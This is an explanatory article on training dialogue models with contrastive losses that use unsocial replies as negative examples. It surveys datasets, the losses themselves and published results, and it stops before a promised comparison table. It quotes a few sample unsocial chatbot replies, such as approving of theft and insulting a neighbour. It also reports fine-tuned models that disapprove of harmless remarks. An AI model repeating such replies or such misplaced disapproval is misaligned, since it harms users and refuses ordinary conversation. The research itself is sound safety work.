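# Contrastive training of dialogue models on unsocial replies: hard negatives, ranking and false negatives

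## Unsocial replies and why models are trained on bad examples

Contrastive training on unsocial replies is a method for making dialogue models, the language models behind chatbots, safer to talk to. During training, the model receives replies it should not give, often written by another model, together with better ones. Training reduces a loss function, a quantity that is lower when the model separates the two kinds of reply more clearly. An unsocial reply is rude, toxic, unethical or dangerous, or goes along with such content from the other speaker. A prosocial reply is decent and steers the other speaker away from anything harmful they propose. Work on the method grew out of problems with the chatbots of around 2020, which learned from internet conversations and reproduced the abuse in them. The same idea is now used in preference training, in which developers fine-tune an assistant on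 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

### What a model learns from conversations alone

A dialogue model takes in the conversation so far, called the context, and produces a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole reply *y* in a context *x* is the product of these steps:

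$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Maximum-likelihood training takes recorded conversations and adjusts the network so that the reply a person actually gave becomes more probable. Its loss for one reply is the negative logarithm of that product:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is computed only from the recorded reply. Raising the probability of that reply's tokens must lower the probability of some others, but the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to cruel replies or harmless ones. As Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) write in *The CRINGE Loss*, standard training "treats all training data as positive examples".

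Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred replies in a set of human preference judgements. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies rose together, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than the preferred ones. Fine-tuning had made dialogue in general more probable, including bad replies.

Dialogue models learn from online conversations, which are not always civil. BlenderBot, Facebook's 2020 chatbot, was trained by maximum likelihood on 1.5 billion Reddit examples, then fine-tuned on more polite, crowdsourced chat. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined 2,000 Reddit threads and found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to inoffensive comments. They suspect that most users answer an offensive comment only if they share its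 view. The chatbots DialoGPT and GPT-3 learned the pattern and agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones.

This kind of agreement can contain no rude words. When a tester told BlenderBot about going to the park to take people's things while they weren't looking, the reply was that this sounded like a lot of fun, followed by a question about pets.

### The datasets behind the word "unsocial"

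*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains 58,137 conversations in which one speaker brings up something objectionable and the other pushes back. GPT-3 wrote the objectionable lines, which spared people from writing them. Crowdworkers wrote the replies and based them on rules of thumb, which are short statements of a social norm. For example, the rule for someone who wants to pull a fire alarm as a prank is that it's wrong to do so when there's no fire. The dataset has about 160,000 different rules.

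Three workers then judged each of the objectionable speaker's turns as casual, as needing caution, or as needing intervention, which covers emergencies where a real person should step in. Their votes determine the final label:

| Label | Votes of the three workers |
|---|---|
| Casual | All three for casual |
| Possibly needs caution | One for caution, none for intervention |
| Probably needs caution | Two for caution, none for intervention |
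| Needs caution | Three for caution |
| Needs intervention | At least one for intervention |

One worker's vote is enough for the label "needs intervention" because missing an emergency could be disastrous. "Possibly needs caution" means two workers out of three saw nothing wrong. The workers disagreed a fair amount, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels also reflect local norms, since all the workers lived in the United States or Canada, and 62% of those who answered a survey leaned liberal.

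These labels describe the remark that a chatbot has to answer and how carefully it should answer, rather than grading the chatbot's reply.

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of graded chatbot replies. It contains 38,000 pairs, each made up of an open question from the Reddit forum AskReddit and an answer from one of three chatbots. For each pair, annotators wrote a rule of thumb that bears on the answer, rated how serious it is to break that rule from 1 ("fine") to 5 ("worst"), and wrote their own answer that respects the rule or stays neutral. The dataset therefore often has both a bad reply and a corrected one for the same question, which a contrastive method needs. But the rules can conflict, so whether a reply is unsocial can depend on which rule one picks. For example, when asked whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally, one chatbot answers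 that it does, to relax, and that it helps with anxiety. This answer violates the rule that it is wrong to break the law, but fits the rule that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) presents Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset that collects chatbots' own mistakes. Crowdworkers tried to goad a bot into saying something offensive and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. The dataset contains 5,784 conversations with nearly 79,000 utterances. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

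Xu and colleagues also tried to build safety into the model itself, which they called "baked-in" safety. They ran a safety classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged the context or the reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, such as a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding, and then trained by maximum likelihood as usual. On 180 adversarial test conversations, human judges accepted 75.6% of this model's replies, up from 55% for the unmodified BlenderBot. The method replaces bad replies rather than using them as negative examples, so the model learns to change the subject.

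### Casual conversations are not safe either

Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, tested whether training on conversations like those in ProsocialDialog fixes the problem. They used four models: BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters), Flan-T5-XL (3 billion), GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). They fine-tuned each on ProsocialDialog and then on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 25,000 ordinary conversations about emotional situations. They compared 500 replies from each model in three settings: the original model with casual prompts, the fine-tuned model with adversarial prompts, and the fine-tuned model with casual prompts. A classifier trained on ProsocialDialog assigned each reply one of the five labels.

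Both the original and the fine-tuned models often gave unsocial replies to casual prompts. Some fine-tuned models did slightly better, but the share of their replies classed as needing intervention remained high. This is surprising and worrying because the last thing these models had trained on was friendly everyday talk. Das and Srihari also report that fine-tuned models did better on adversarial prompts, but this is harder to interpret because the original models never received adversarial prompts, so the comparison changes both the model and the prompts.

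Part of the trouble is that a model that has learned to disapprove will overgeneralise and disapprove in the wrong places. In one of their examples, someone describes the driver in the next car opening the door and throwing up. After the same two rounds of fine-tuning, a small T5 model replied, "You should be so mad at them". Kim and colleagues had warned that training on ProsocialDialog alone could produce a "negativity-prone chatbot", and recommended mixing it with more cheerful data.

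Human annotators checked 100 replies from each model and agreed moderately with the classifier, with kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.48 for GPT2-XL to 0.67 for BlenderBot. A version of the classifier got 76.7% of the labels right on ProsocialDialog's test set, but the audit used it to grade chatbot replies with labels meant for the remarks a chatbot has to answer. The audit is therefore decent evidence that the problem exists, but its estimate of the problem's size is unreliable.

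Das and Srihari ran the classifier over human-written casual datasets, and it labelled roughly 4 to 10% of utterances as something other than casual. The classifier errs on nearly a quarter of its own test set, so mistakes alone could account for that share. The count also includes "possibly needs caution", the label for a single vote of concern. Still, if some of those utterances are unsocial, maximum-likelihood training on apparently clean chat makes a model more likely to produce them.

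### Other remedies and their costs

Developers can reduce unsocial replies by filtering the training data instead of training on bad examples, but filtering has limits. Xu and colleagues tested it on a 400-million-parameter model. When they dropped every exchange that a safety classifier flagged, 70% of the Reddit data remained, and the share of replies to Reddit comments that another classifier judged unsafe fell from 15.9% to 5.8%. When they dropped every author with more than 12% flagged posts, just 30% of the data remained and the unsafe share fell only to 11.1%, apparently because many otherwise civil people are sometimes abusive. Filtering also leaves a model without training on hostile messages, which matters because dialogue models tend to copy from the message they are answering. Nor does removing offensive phrases stop a model from being offensive in cleaner language. DialoGPT's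 developers had removed threads with such phrases, but Baheti and colleagues found that it still replied offensively in 179 of 2,000 threads. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, against 40% of GPT-3's.

Filtering may even make later safety training harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo on varying amounts of toxic text. More toxic text made the base model more toxic, but it also gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards. The effect of filtering seems to depend on the method. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested ways to remove a subject such as medicine from a model, and found that cutting individual tokens improved later control over the model, while cutting whole documents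 made it worse. Toxicity is harder to filter than medicine because the words used in insults also appear in harmless text.

Output screening uses a classifier to check the model's replies before the user sees them. On the adversarial test of Xu and colleagues, this worked better than every other method. With an ordinary safety classifier, 87.2% of replies were acceptable, and with one also trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, 94.4% were. People found the conversations about as engaging as before. However, someone has to run a second model, anyone who downloads an open model can remove the classifier, and false alarms interrupt harmless conversations. Blocking lists of bad words reduced the share of flagged replies to Reddit comments only from 10% to 9.1% or 7.9%, depending on the list, because the model composed offensive sentences from permitted words.

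A screen also needs a replacement for the reply it blocks, usually a canned line. Human judges preferred the unmodified BlenderBot by 60 to 40 over a version trained to fall back on a stock apology. When the fallback was a random change of topic, they preferred the unmodified model by only 54 to 46, which was not a significant difference. Kim and colleagues also object that an imprecise trigger can shut down harmless conversations about race or gender and so exclude the people who most need to have them.

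*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the numerical form of the model's input during generation without changing its weights, which suits models that a developer cannot retrain. Developers can also put examples of bad answers in the prompt, but *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) notes that this depends on how well the model already follows instructions and reasons, so weaker models gain less.

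### The case for negatives

Screening and prompting leave the model's weights unchanged, so the underlying model is as likely as before to produce an unsocial reply. Training on negatives, which are replies that the loss pushes away or makes less probable, changes the weights.

Adolphs and colleagues compared ways to make a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot reply safely to toxic prompts. A safety classifier passed 59.4% of the baseline's replies. Having a second model choose the best of several candidates raised this to 74.6%, and an older loss that penalises bad tokens raised it to 86.7%. Their own loss, CRINGE, reached 94.5% after one round of training and 99.9% after further rounds in which the model trained on its own labelled replies. The 94.5% figure is more reliable, because the labels in the further rounds came from the same classifier that later scored the test. Word overlap with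 human replies in ordinary chat did not fall, so by that measure the model had not become safer by being evasive.

The clearest measurement of what negative examples add comes from outside dialogue. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong ones, then chose the answer with the greatest difference in log-probability between the two copies. The base model scored 60%. Training on right answers alone raised the score to 66%, and adding wrong answers raised it to 81%. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers gained nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers gained less than one. A few dozen wrong answers cannot teach much science, and Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but gave too much probability to answers that merely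 sounded right, and that training on right answers hardly reduced that probability.

This applies only partly to chatbots, because that model picked from a list and never had to write anything. Also, a wrong exam answer is wrong for everyone, which isn't true of the marijuana reply.

A loss can act on a negative by lowering its probability, as CRINGE does, or by changing how the network represents it. The second route relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a network computes from a text, ideally so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such vectors *u* and *v* line up:

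$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Das and Srihari first rank candidate replies by how bad they are, then use this measure in a loss that compares the replies' embeddings with the embedding of the context.

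## Contrastive losses that compare representations of replies

The loss that Das and Srihari apply to their ranked replies comes from image recognition, where researchers trained networks to match photographs of the same person or object by comparing embeddings. The same losses work for dialogue if the context replaces the photograph to be matched, with a good reply as the positive and a bad or unrelated reply as a negative. In the formulas below, $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between the context and the positive, and $s^-$ is the cosine similarity between the context and a negative.

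### The triplet margin loss

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face-recognition network at Google on triplets of photographs: one of a person, another of the same person, and one of somebody else. Call their embeddings *a*, *p* and *n*. The two photographs of one person should lie closer together than the photographs of different people, with some room to spare:

$$\lVert a-p\rVert^2 + \alpha < \lVert a-n\rVert^2$$

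The loss is the amount by which a triplet misses this condition, or zero if it meets it. FaceNet scales every embedding to length one, and for such vectors the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos$. Substituting this into the condition, and dropping a factor of two that only changes the scale, gives the form used for text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max(0,\; s^- - s^+ + m), \qquad m = \alpha/2$$

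Here *m* is the margin by which the better reply must beat the worse one for the loss to be zero. FaceNet's α was 0.2, equivalent to a margin of 0.1 in cosine similarity.

As long as the loss is above zero, it raises $s^+$ and lowers $s^-$ with equal and constant strength. Once it reaches zero, the triplet no longer changes the network. Schroff and colleagues found that many possible triplets met the condition easily, so they searched each batch for harder ones, which has its own problems. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so replies that score 0.60 and 0.50 give the same loss as replies that score 0.10 and 0.

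### InfoNCE

A triplet compares the positive with one negative at a time. InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, compares it with many. Applied to dialogue, training mixes the true reply to a context *c* with N − 1 replies drawn at random, and the model has to pick out the true one. The model gives each reply *x* a positive score $f(x,c)$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true reply's share of the total score:

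$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{f(x^+,c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j,c)}$$

Bayes' rule gives the best possible score. Suppose the true reply comes from $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of replies to this context, and the others come from $p(x)$, the distribution of replies in general. The chance that reply *i* is the true one is then proportional to $p(x_i \mid c)$ times the product of $p(x_l)$ over all the other replies. Dividing by the product of $p(x_l)$ over all N replies gives

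$$P(i \text{ is the true reply}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j} p(x_j \mid c)/p(x_j)}$$

The loss is lowest when the model's shares match these probabilities, so the best score is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$. This ratio measures how much more likely a reply is in this context than in general. "I don't know" fits so many conversations that its ratio can be close to one even when it is the most probable reply.

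Most later work uses cosine similarity as the basis of the score and divides it by a temperature τ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum_{k} \exp(s^-_k/\tau)}$$

The original loss had no temperature, as *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) points out. Some rescaling is useful with cosines because they lie between −1 and 1. Without rescaling, the largest exponential could be only about seven times the smallest, so the model could never give any reply a probability close to 1.

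### Sohn's N-pair loss

Two years before InfoNCE, Sohn (2016), in *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective*, had proposed a loss of nearly the same form. His complaint about the triplet loss was that an update could move an example away from one negative and leave it close to many others. He therefore compared each example with N − 1 negatives at once. With *f* for the example's embedding, $f^+$ for the positive's and $f_k$ for the negatives', the loss is

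$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sohn}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \exp(f^\top f_k - f^\top f^+)\Big)$$

Writing the 1 as $\exp(f^\top f^+ - f^\top f^+)$ and rearranging turns this loss into InfoNCE with plain dot products in place of cosines and no temperature. Sohn did not scale the embeddings to length one because that would keep the dot products below 1 and make training difficult. He penalized long embeddings instead.

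The N-pair loss is named for how Sohn fills a batch, with N pairs of images from N different classes. The second image of each pair serves as the positive for its partner and as a negative for the other pairs. The network then computes only 2N embeddings, instead of the N(N + 1) it would need with separate negatives for each example. With the 72 pairs in his experiments, this means 144 embeddings instead of 5,256. On a task with 333 car models, the N-pair loss reached 88.4% accuracy without searching for hard negatives, while the triplet loss reached 70.2% without the search and 83.2% with it. Dialogue researchers fill batches in the same way, using the reply from each conversation as an in-batch negative for all the others.

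### The losses on three replies

Suppose a context has three candidate replies: a good one whose cosine similarity to the context is 0.60, a bad one at 0.55, and an unrelated one at 0.10. The table gives the margin loss at a margin of 0.1 and the quantities in InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1.

| Reply | Cosine | Margin loss against the good reply | exp(cosine/τ) | InfoNCE probability | Share of the push on negatives |
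|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | – | 403.4 | 62.0% | – |
| Close and bad | 0.55 | 0.05 | 244.7 | 37.6% | 98.9% |
| Unrelated | 0.10 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The margin loss is 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.05 for the close bad reply. The same sum is negative for the unrelated reply, so the loss is zero. The InfoNCE loss is −log 0.620, or 0.48. Guessing at random among three replies would give log 3, or 1.10.

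The last column comes from the gradient, which measures how strongly training changes each similarity. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive it for this kind of loss. If $P_k$ is the InfoNCE probability of negative *k*, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s^-_k} = \frac{P_k}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s^+} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k P_k$$

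Here the push is 3.76 on the close bad reply and 0.04 on the unrelated one. The pull on the good reply is their sum, 3.80. Each negative's share of the total push is its exponential term divided by the sum of the negatives' exponential terms.

InfoNCE thus gives all negatives the same label but pushes hardest on those most similar to the context, regardless of how bad they are. If the close reply were merely curt and the unrelated one a vicious insult, they would still receive 98.9% and 1.1% of the push, because the formula has no term for severity.

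Kimouche and Touila (2026), in *Cascading Circle Loss*, describe the same difficulty in legal search, where a clause can be partly relevant to a question. Such a clause is pulled too close to the question if treated as a positive and pushed too far away if treated as a negative. They use InfoNCE only to separate the best clause from the irrelevant ones, and order the partly relevant ones with a separate loss. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) uses extra information to change the weighting inside InfoNCE. It gives each negative its own temperature, which more strongly pushes away negatives likely to come from the same domain as the example.

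A lower temperature concentrates the push on the most similar negatives. At a temperature of 0.5, the close bad reply's share would fall from 98.9% to 71%, and at 1 to 61%. Wang and Liu show that as the temperature approaches zero, InfoNCE becomes a triplet loss with no margin that pushes on only the most similar negative, and that at very high temperatures it pushes equally on all of them. Both extremes performed badly in their image experiments.

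*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) reports a similar pattern, with image classification accuracy of 59.7% at a temperature of 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1 and 58.0% at 1. In a comparison of losses, InfoNCE reached 63.9% and the triplet loss reached 50.9%, or 57.5% with a search for harder negatives. The paper's explanation is that only InfoNCE weights negatives by how hard they are. The experiments used no information about which negatives were worse than others, so they don't show which loss is better when someone can rank the negatives.

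The three-reply example also overstates how large a share of the push a hard negative gets in practice. At a temperature of 0.1, the combined push on 90 unrelated replies with cosine 0.10 equals the push on the one close bad reply. With 1,000 such replies, the close one gets only about 8% of the total. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) measured this effect in training on images. The gradient on the hard negative was about a third as large as the gradient on the positive in batches of 256, and less than a fifth as large in batches of 1,024. Smaller batches made the model worse overall, so the paper proposes adding a margin to the loss.

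### CoNT's sum over ranked pairs

Das and Srihari's loss comes directly from CoNT, a method for training text generators by An, Feng and colleagues (2022). They tested it mainly on translation and summarisation, where every input has a reference output written by a person. The models are encoder-decoders, in which one network (the encoder) reads the input and another (the decoder) writes the output.

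CoNT has no fixed division into one positive and many negatives. It ranks all the candidates with an oracle function, such as word overlap with the reference, and takes every possible pair. In each pair, the higher-ranked candidate $y^+$ is the positive and the lower-ranked candidate $y^-$ the negative. The loss is the sum of the margin losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoNT}} = \sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \max\big(0,\; \cos(z_x, z_{y^-}) - \cos(z_x, z_{y^+}) + \xi\big)$$

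The vector $z_x$ represents the input and $z_y$ a candidate. The margin ξ grows with the distance between the two ranks.

An and colleagues call this an "N-pairs" loss and cite Sohn, but it shares only the name with his loss. Sohn's formula has one positive per example, a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, no ranks and no margin. Das and Srihari also cite Sohn for their "n-pair" loss, and their formula is CoNT's. (They describe the positive and negative in terms of "higher rank", and the formula works only if a higher rank means a worse candidate.)

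If the three replies are ranked good, then close but bad, then unrelated, with a fixed margin of 0.1, the pair of good and bad replies has a loss of 0.05 and the other two pairs have a loss of 0, so the total is 0.05. If the unrelated reply is harmless and is ranked above the bad one instead, that pair has a loss of 0.55 − 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the total rises to 0.60. Two pairs now push the bad reply away from the context, whereas InfoNCE would give the same loss for either order. However, the ranking loss also pulls the harmless but irrelevant reply towards the context, because that reply has to score higher than the bad one.

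### How CoNT trains

Training begins with a warm-up, in which the model learns from the reference outputs by maximum likelihood until its loss on held-out data stops falling. Without the warm-up, the model's own outputs would be too poor to make useful negatives. The contrastive phase then repeats these steps for each batch:

1. The encoder and decoder process the inputs and reference outputs. CoNT averages the network's internal states over all tokens, which gives one vector for each text.
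2. The model generates candidates of its own by diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search extends several of the most probable partial sentences at once and tends to end with near-copies. The diverse version splits the search into groups and forces them to differ.
3. CoNT adds reference outputs that belong to other inputs in the batch. In most of the experiments each input had up to 16 candidates, of which 12 came from the model.
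4. The oracle function scores every candidate against the reference, and CoNT ranks them by score.
5. CoNT forms all the pairs, adds their losses to the maximum-likelihood loss, and updates the model.

Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. The model generates new candidates at every step, so as it improves, its negatives become better sentences and harder to tell from the reference. Training on them also addresses exposure bias. In maximum-likelihood training, the model always continues from a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes.

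All this makes training take two to four times as long as maximum-likelihood training alone. Most of the extra time goes to the warm-up and to generating candidates, because the model has to generate token by token. An and colleagues saved three quarters of the training time on German-to-English translation by stopping the contrastive phase after 10,000 steps instead of 40,000, and still improved on maximum likelihood by 0.8 BLEU points. BLEU measures overlap with the reference in short sequences of words, on a scale from 0 to 100.

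### Using the similarity when the model writes

The pairwise loss teaches the model a similarity score, but ordinary beam search picks the final output by probability alone. A model could learn to place the better candidate closer to the input and still output the worse one. CoNT therefore includes the similarity in the choice among the candidates that beam search returns:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{\hat y}\; \Big\{ \alpha \cos(z_x, z_{\hat y}) + (1-\alpha) \prod_t p(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t}) \Big\}$$

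In this formula, α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to FaceNet's margin. Suppose a bad reply has probability 0.020 and cosine 0.55, and a good one has probability 0.012 and cosine 0.60. The bad reply ranks higher by probability alone. With α at 0.5, the good reply ranks higher, scoring 0.306 against 0.285.

The probability of a whole sentence is usually tiny, so under the formula as printed, the cosine almost entirely determines the score. Beam search normally corrects its scores for sentence length, and An and colleagues set such a correction, so probability and cosine were probably more evenly balanced in their experiments. Comparing the vectors hardly slows generation because beam search has already computed them. Das and Srihari use the same rule but multiply the cosine by a prosocial score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is social.

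### How well CoNT worked

The most detailed comparison is on WMT'16 Ro-En, a Romanian-to-English translation benchmark, with T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters. Maximum-likelihood training alone scored 28.21 BLEU. The contrastive versions scored as follows:

| Loss | In-batch negatives only | In-batch negatives and the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 27.79 | 29.64 |
| CoNT's ranked pairs | 29.86 | 30.91 |

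With in-batch negatives only, InfoNCE did slightly worse than no contrastive training. One likely reason is that sentences about other subjects are too easy to reject. An and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a model trained only by maximum likelihood on another dataset and found that it already separated such sentences from the reference. In *Contrastive Learning for Inference in Dialogue* (2023), Ishii, Xu and colleagues added InfoNCE to the training of models that draw inferences from conversations. They also expected in-batch negatives to give a weak signal because such negatives are so dissimilar.

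An and colleagues attribute CoNT's advantage over InfoNCE to the ranking, but their comparison also changes the shape of the loss. The other translation tests support their explanation. When the negatives came only from the batch, replacing InfoNCE with ranked pairs added 0.02 BLEU on German-to-English and 0.13 on English-to-German. When the candidates included the model's own outputs, the same change added 1.09 and 0.69. The new loss therefore helped most when the candidates differed in quality. The large gain from in-batch negatives alone on the Romanian task is harder to explain this way.

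Without the similarity term at decoding, CoNT scored 30.54 on the Romanian task. So 2.33 of the 2.70 points it gained over maximum likelihood came from changes to the model's own probabilities, and the rest came from using the similarity. On German-to-English, most of the gain came from the similarity term. CoNT raised the score from 34.18 to 34.69 without the term and to 35.55 with it. On that task, adding the term helped the model trained on ranked pairs across a wide range of weights, but not the one trained with InfoNCE.

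An and colleagues used BLEU both to rank candidates in training and to score the test, so part of the gain may come from fitting BLEU rather than translating better. They checked this with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. On the Romanian task, BERTScore rose only from 69.09 to 69.33. On German-to-English, where the BLEU gain was half as large, it rose from 62.28 to 63.38. Two annotators also ranked four versions of each of 60 German-to-English translations, including the human reference, and gave CoNT an average rank of 2.48 against 3.29 for maximum likelihood. The German-to-English improvement therefore looks real, but the Romanian BLEU scores probably overstate the gain in quality.

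### Why similarity does not settle probability

A developer who trains on unsocial replies wants the model to stop generating them, but none of these losses includes the probability of a bad reply. The losses are low when the reply's vector is far enough from the context's vector.

In CoNT, a candidate's vector is an average of the internal states that the decoder uses to compute token probabilities. Moving the vector will therefore usually change the probabilities too, which would explain why CoNT improved translations even without the similarity term. But the layer that turns states into probabilities is more sensitive to some changes than to others. Training can create the required gap through changes that barely affect this layer's output, leaving the bad reply almost as probable as before.

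The connection is looser in Das and Srihari's method, which takes the vectors for both the context and the replies from the encoder. The contrastive loss affects the decoder's output only by changing the encoder that supplies its input. When the model writes a reply, the encoder processes only the context and any accompanying rule of thumb. Training can thus change how the encoder represents an unsocial reply with little effect on whether the decoder writes it.

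Using the similarity at decoding makes up for some of this, but many chatbots sample each token from the model's probabilities without using the learned similarity. Even with the similarity rule, the model will output an unsocial reply if all eight candidates from a beam search are unsocial. Average BLEU scores are also a poor guide to safety, because they measure typical output, and a chatbot with many users can do harm with a reply it gives once in a thousand conversations.

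Representation losses can still be useful for safety. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, apply a triplet loss to a model's internal states to make harmful answers less likely, which they call a "proxy objective". The alternative is to put the probability itself into the loss. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, also compare candidates with the reference through the decoder's states, but only to decide which candidate is better. They then apply a margin to the difference in log-probability between the two candidates. *Click* (2023) applies the same kind of margin to undesirable text, so training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply.

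## Contrastive losses that lower the probability of bad replies

A loss can also directly lower the probability of a bad reply. This is difficult because people judge a reply as a whole, while the model assigns probabilities one token at a time, and most tokens in a bad reply are harmless. For example, if someone complains that a neighbour's dog barked all night, a chatbot might answer, "You should talk to that idiot." Five of the six words could also appear in a polite reply. If each word is one token, the model might give "to" a probability of 0.95, because little else can follow "You should talk", and "idiot" a probability of 0.20.

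### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their loss lowers the probability of selected tokens. Applying it to every token of a bad reply $y^-$ gives

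$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \log\big(1 - p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big)$$

Training adds this term, multiplied by a weight, to the usual maximum-likelihood loss on good replies. A token with probability 0 contributes nothing, and the contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Here the insult "idiot" contributes −log 0.80, or 0.22, while the harmless word "to" contributes −log 0.05, or 3.00, which is more than 13 times as much.

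The gradient has the same bias. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the gradient with respect to a token's score. The downward push on a penalised token equals its current probability, which is 0.95 for "to" and 0.20 for "idiot". All other tokens rise in proportion to their own probabilities, so penalising "to" after "You should talk" raises words that hardly fit.

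The same paper attributes the method's instability to a factor of p/(1 − p) in the upward pushes, which is 19 for "to". But this factor multiplies the other tokens' probabilities, which sum to only 1 − p, so the upward pushes add up to p. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves that the downward and upward pushes together never exceed twice the penalised probability. The push on the scores therefore stays bounded even when the loss becomes very large. In a bad reply, the larger problem is that most of the push falls on the wrong words.

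Repetition is easier to penalise token by token than offensiveness, because a program can find the tokens at fault. Welleck and colleagues penalised tokens that had already appeared or that belonged to a repeated phrase. They also proposed a "sequence-level" version, so called because the model first writes a whole continuation, though the loss still penalises individual tokens in it. With offensive replies, the label usually covers the entire reply and doesn't show which word made it offensive.

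### CRINGE

Adolphs and colleagues compare each bad token with an alternative. At each position in a bad reply, training proceeds as follows:

1. The model scores every possible next token.
2. The procedure sets aside the token in the bad reply and takes the highest-scoring others, five in the safety experiments.
3. It draws one of these at random, favouring the more probable ones.
4. The loss penalises the bad token if its score is high relative to the score of the alternative.

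With $s^-$ for the bad token's score and $s^+$ for the alternative's, the loss at one position is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\big(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\big)$$

The difference between two tokens' scores equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The downward push on the bad token is therefore $p^-/(p^- + p^+)$, and the alternative gets an equal push upwards. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.20 and the alternative, "person", has a probability of 0.25, the push is 0.20/0.45, or 0.44.

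This helps when many continuations are possible. Unlikelihood training gives an insult with a probability of 0.01 a downward push of only 0.01, while CRINGE gives it a push of 0.33 if the alternative has a probability of 0.02. CRINGE is therefore better at keeping an improbable insult below the model's most probable words.

However, the loss also lowers the probability of harmless words in a bad reply. If the alternative to "to" is "with", which has a probability of 0.02, the push on "to" is 0.98. The alternative may also be another insult, such as "moron" for "idiot", and training would then make that insult more probable. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the model already being good enough to supply reasonable alternatives.

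### Click and the probability of the whole reply

*Click* compares complete replies. For each prompt, the model writes 20 replies, and a classifier labels them as safe or toxic. Each toxic reply $y^-$ then receives a safe partner $y^+$ of similar probability, and the loss, with a margin γ, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Click}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + \log p(y^- \mid x) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)\big)$$

Training also includes the maximum-likelihood loss on safe replies, which helps preserve the model's ability to write.

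Suppose the safe partner is "You should talk to that person." The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the first five terms are identical. They cancel:

$$\log p(y^- \mid x) - \log p(y^+ \mid x) = \log 0.20 - \log 0.25 = -0.22$$

Only the last word now affects the loss, so training lowers the score of "idiot" and raises the score of "person" by the same amount. With the margin of 20 used for toxic language, the loss is 19.78. It reaches zero only when the polite reply is about 485 million times as probable as the rude one, so in practice training keeps widening the gap between them for a long time. In the experiments, larger margins reduced toxicity and made the text slightly less fluent.

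The cancellation is less complete if the safe reply is "That sounds exhausting." The table compares the downward push on each word's score under the three losses. Click's figures apply while its loss is above zero, and all figures leave out the weights developers put on each loss.

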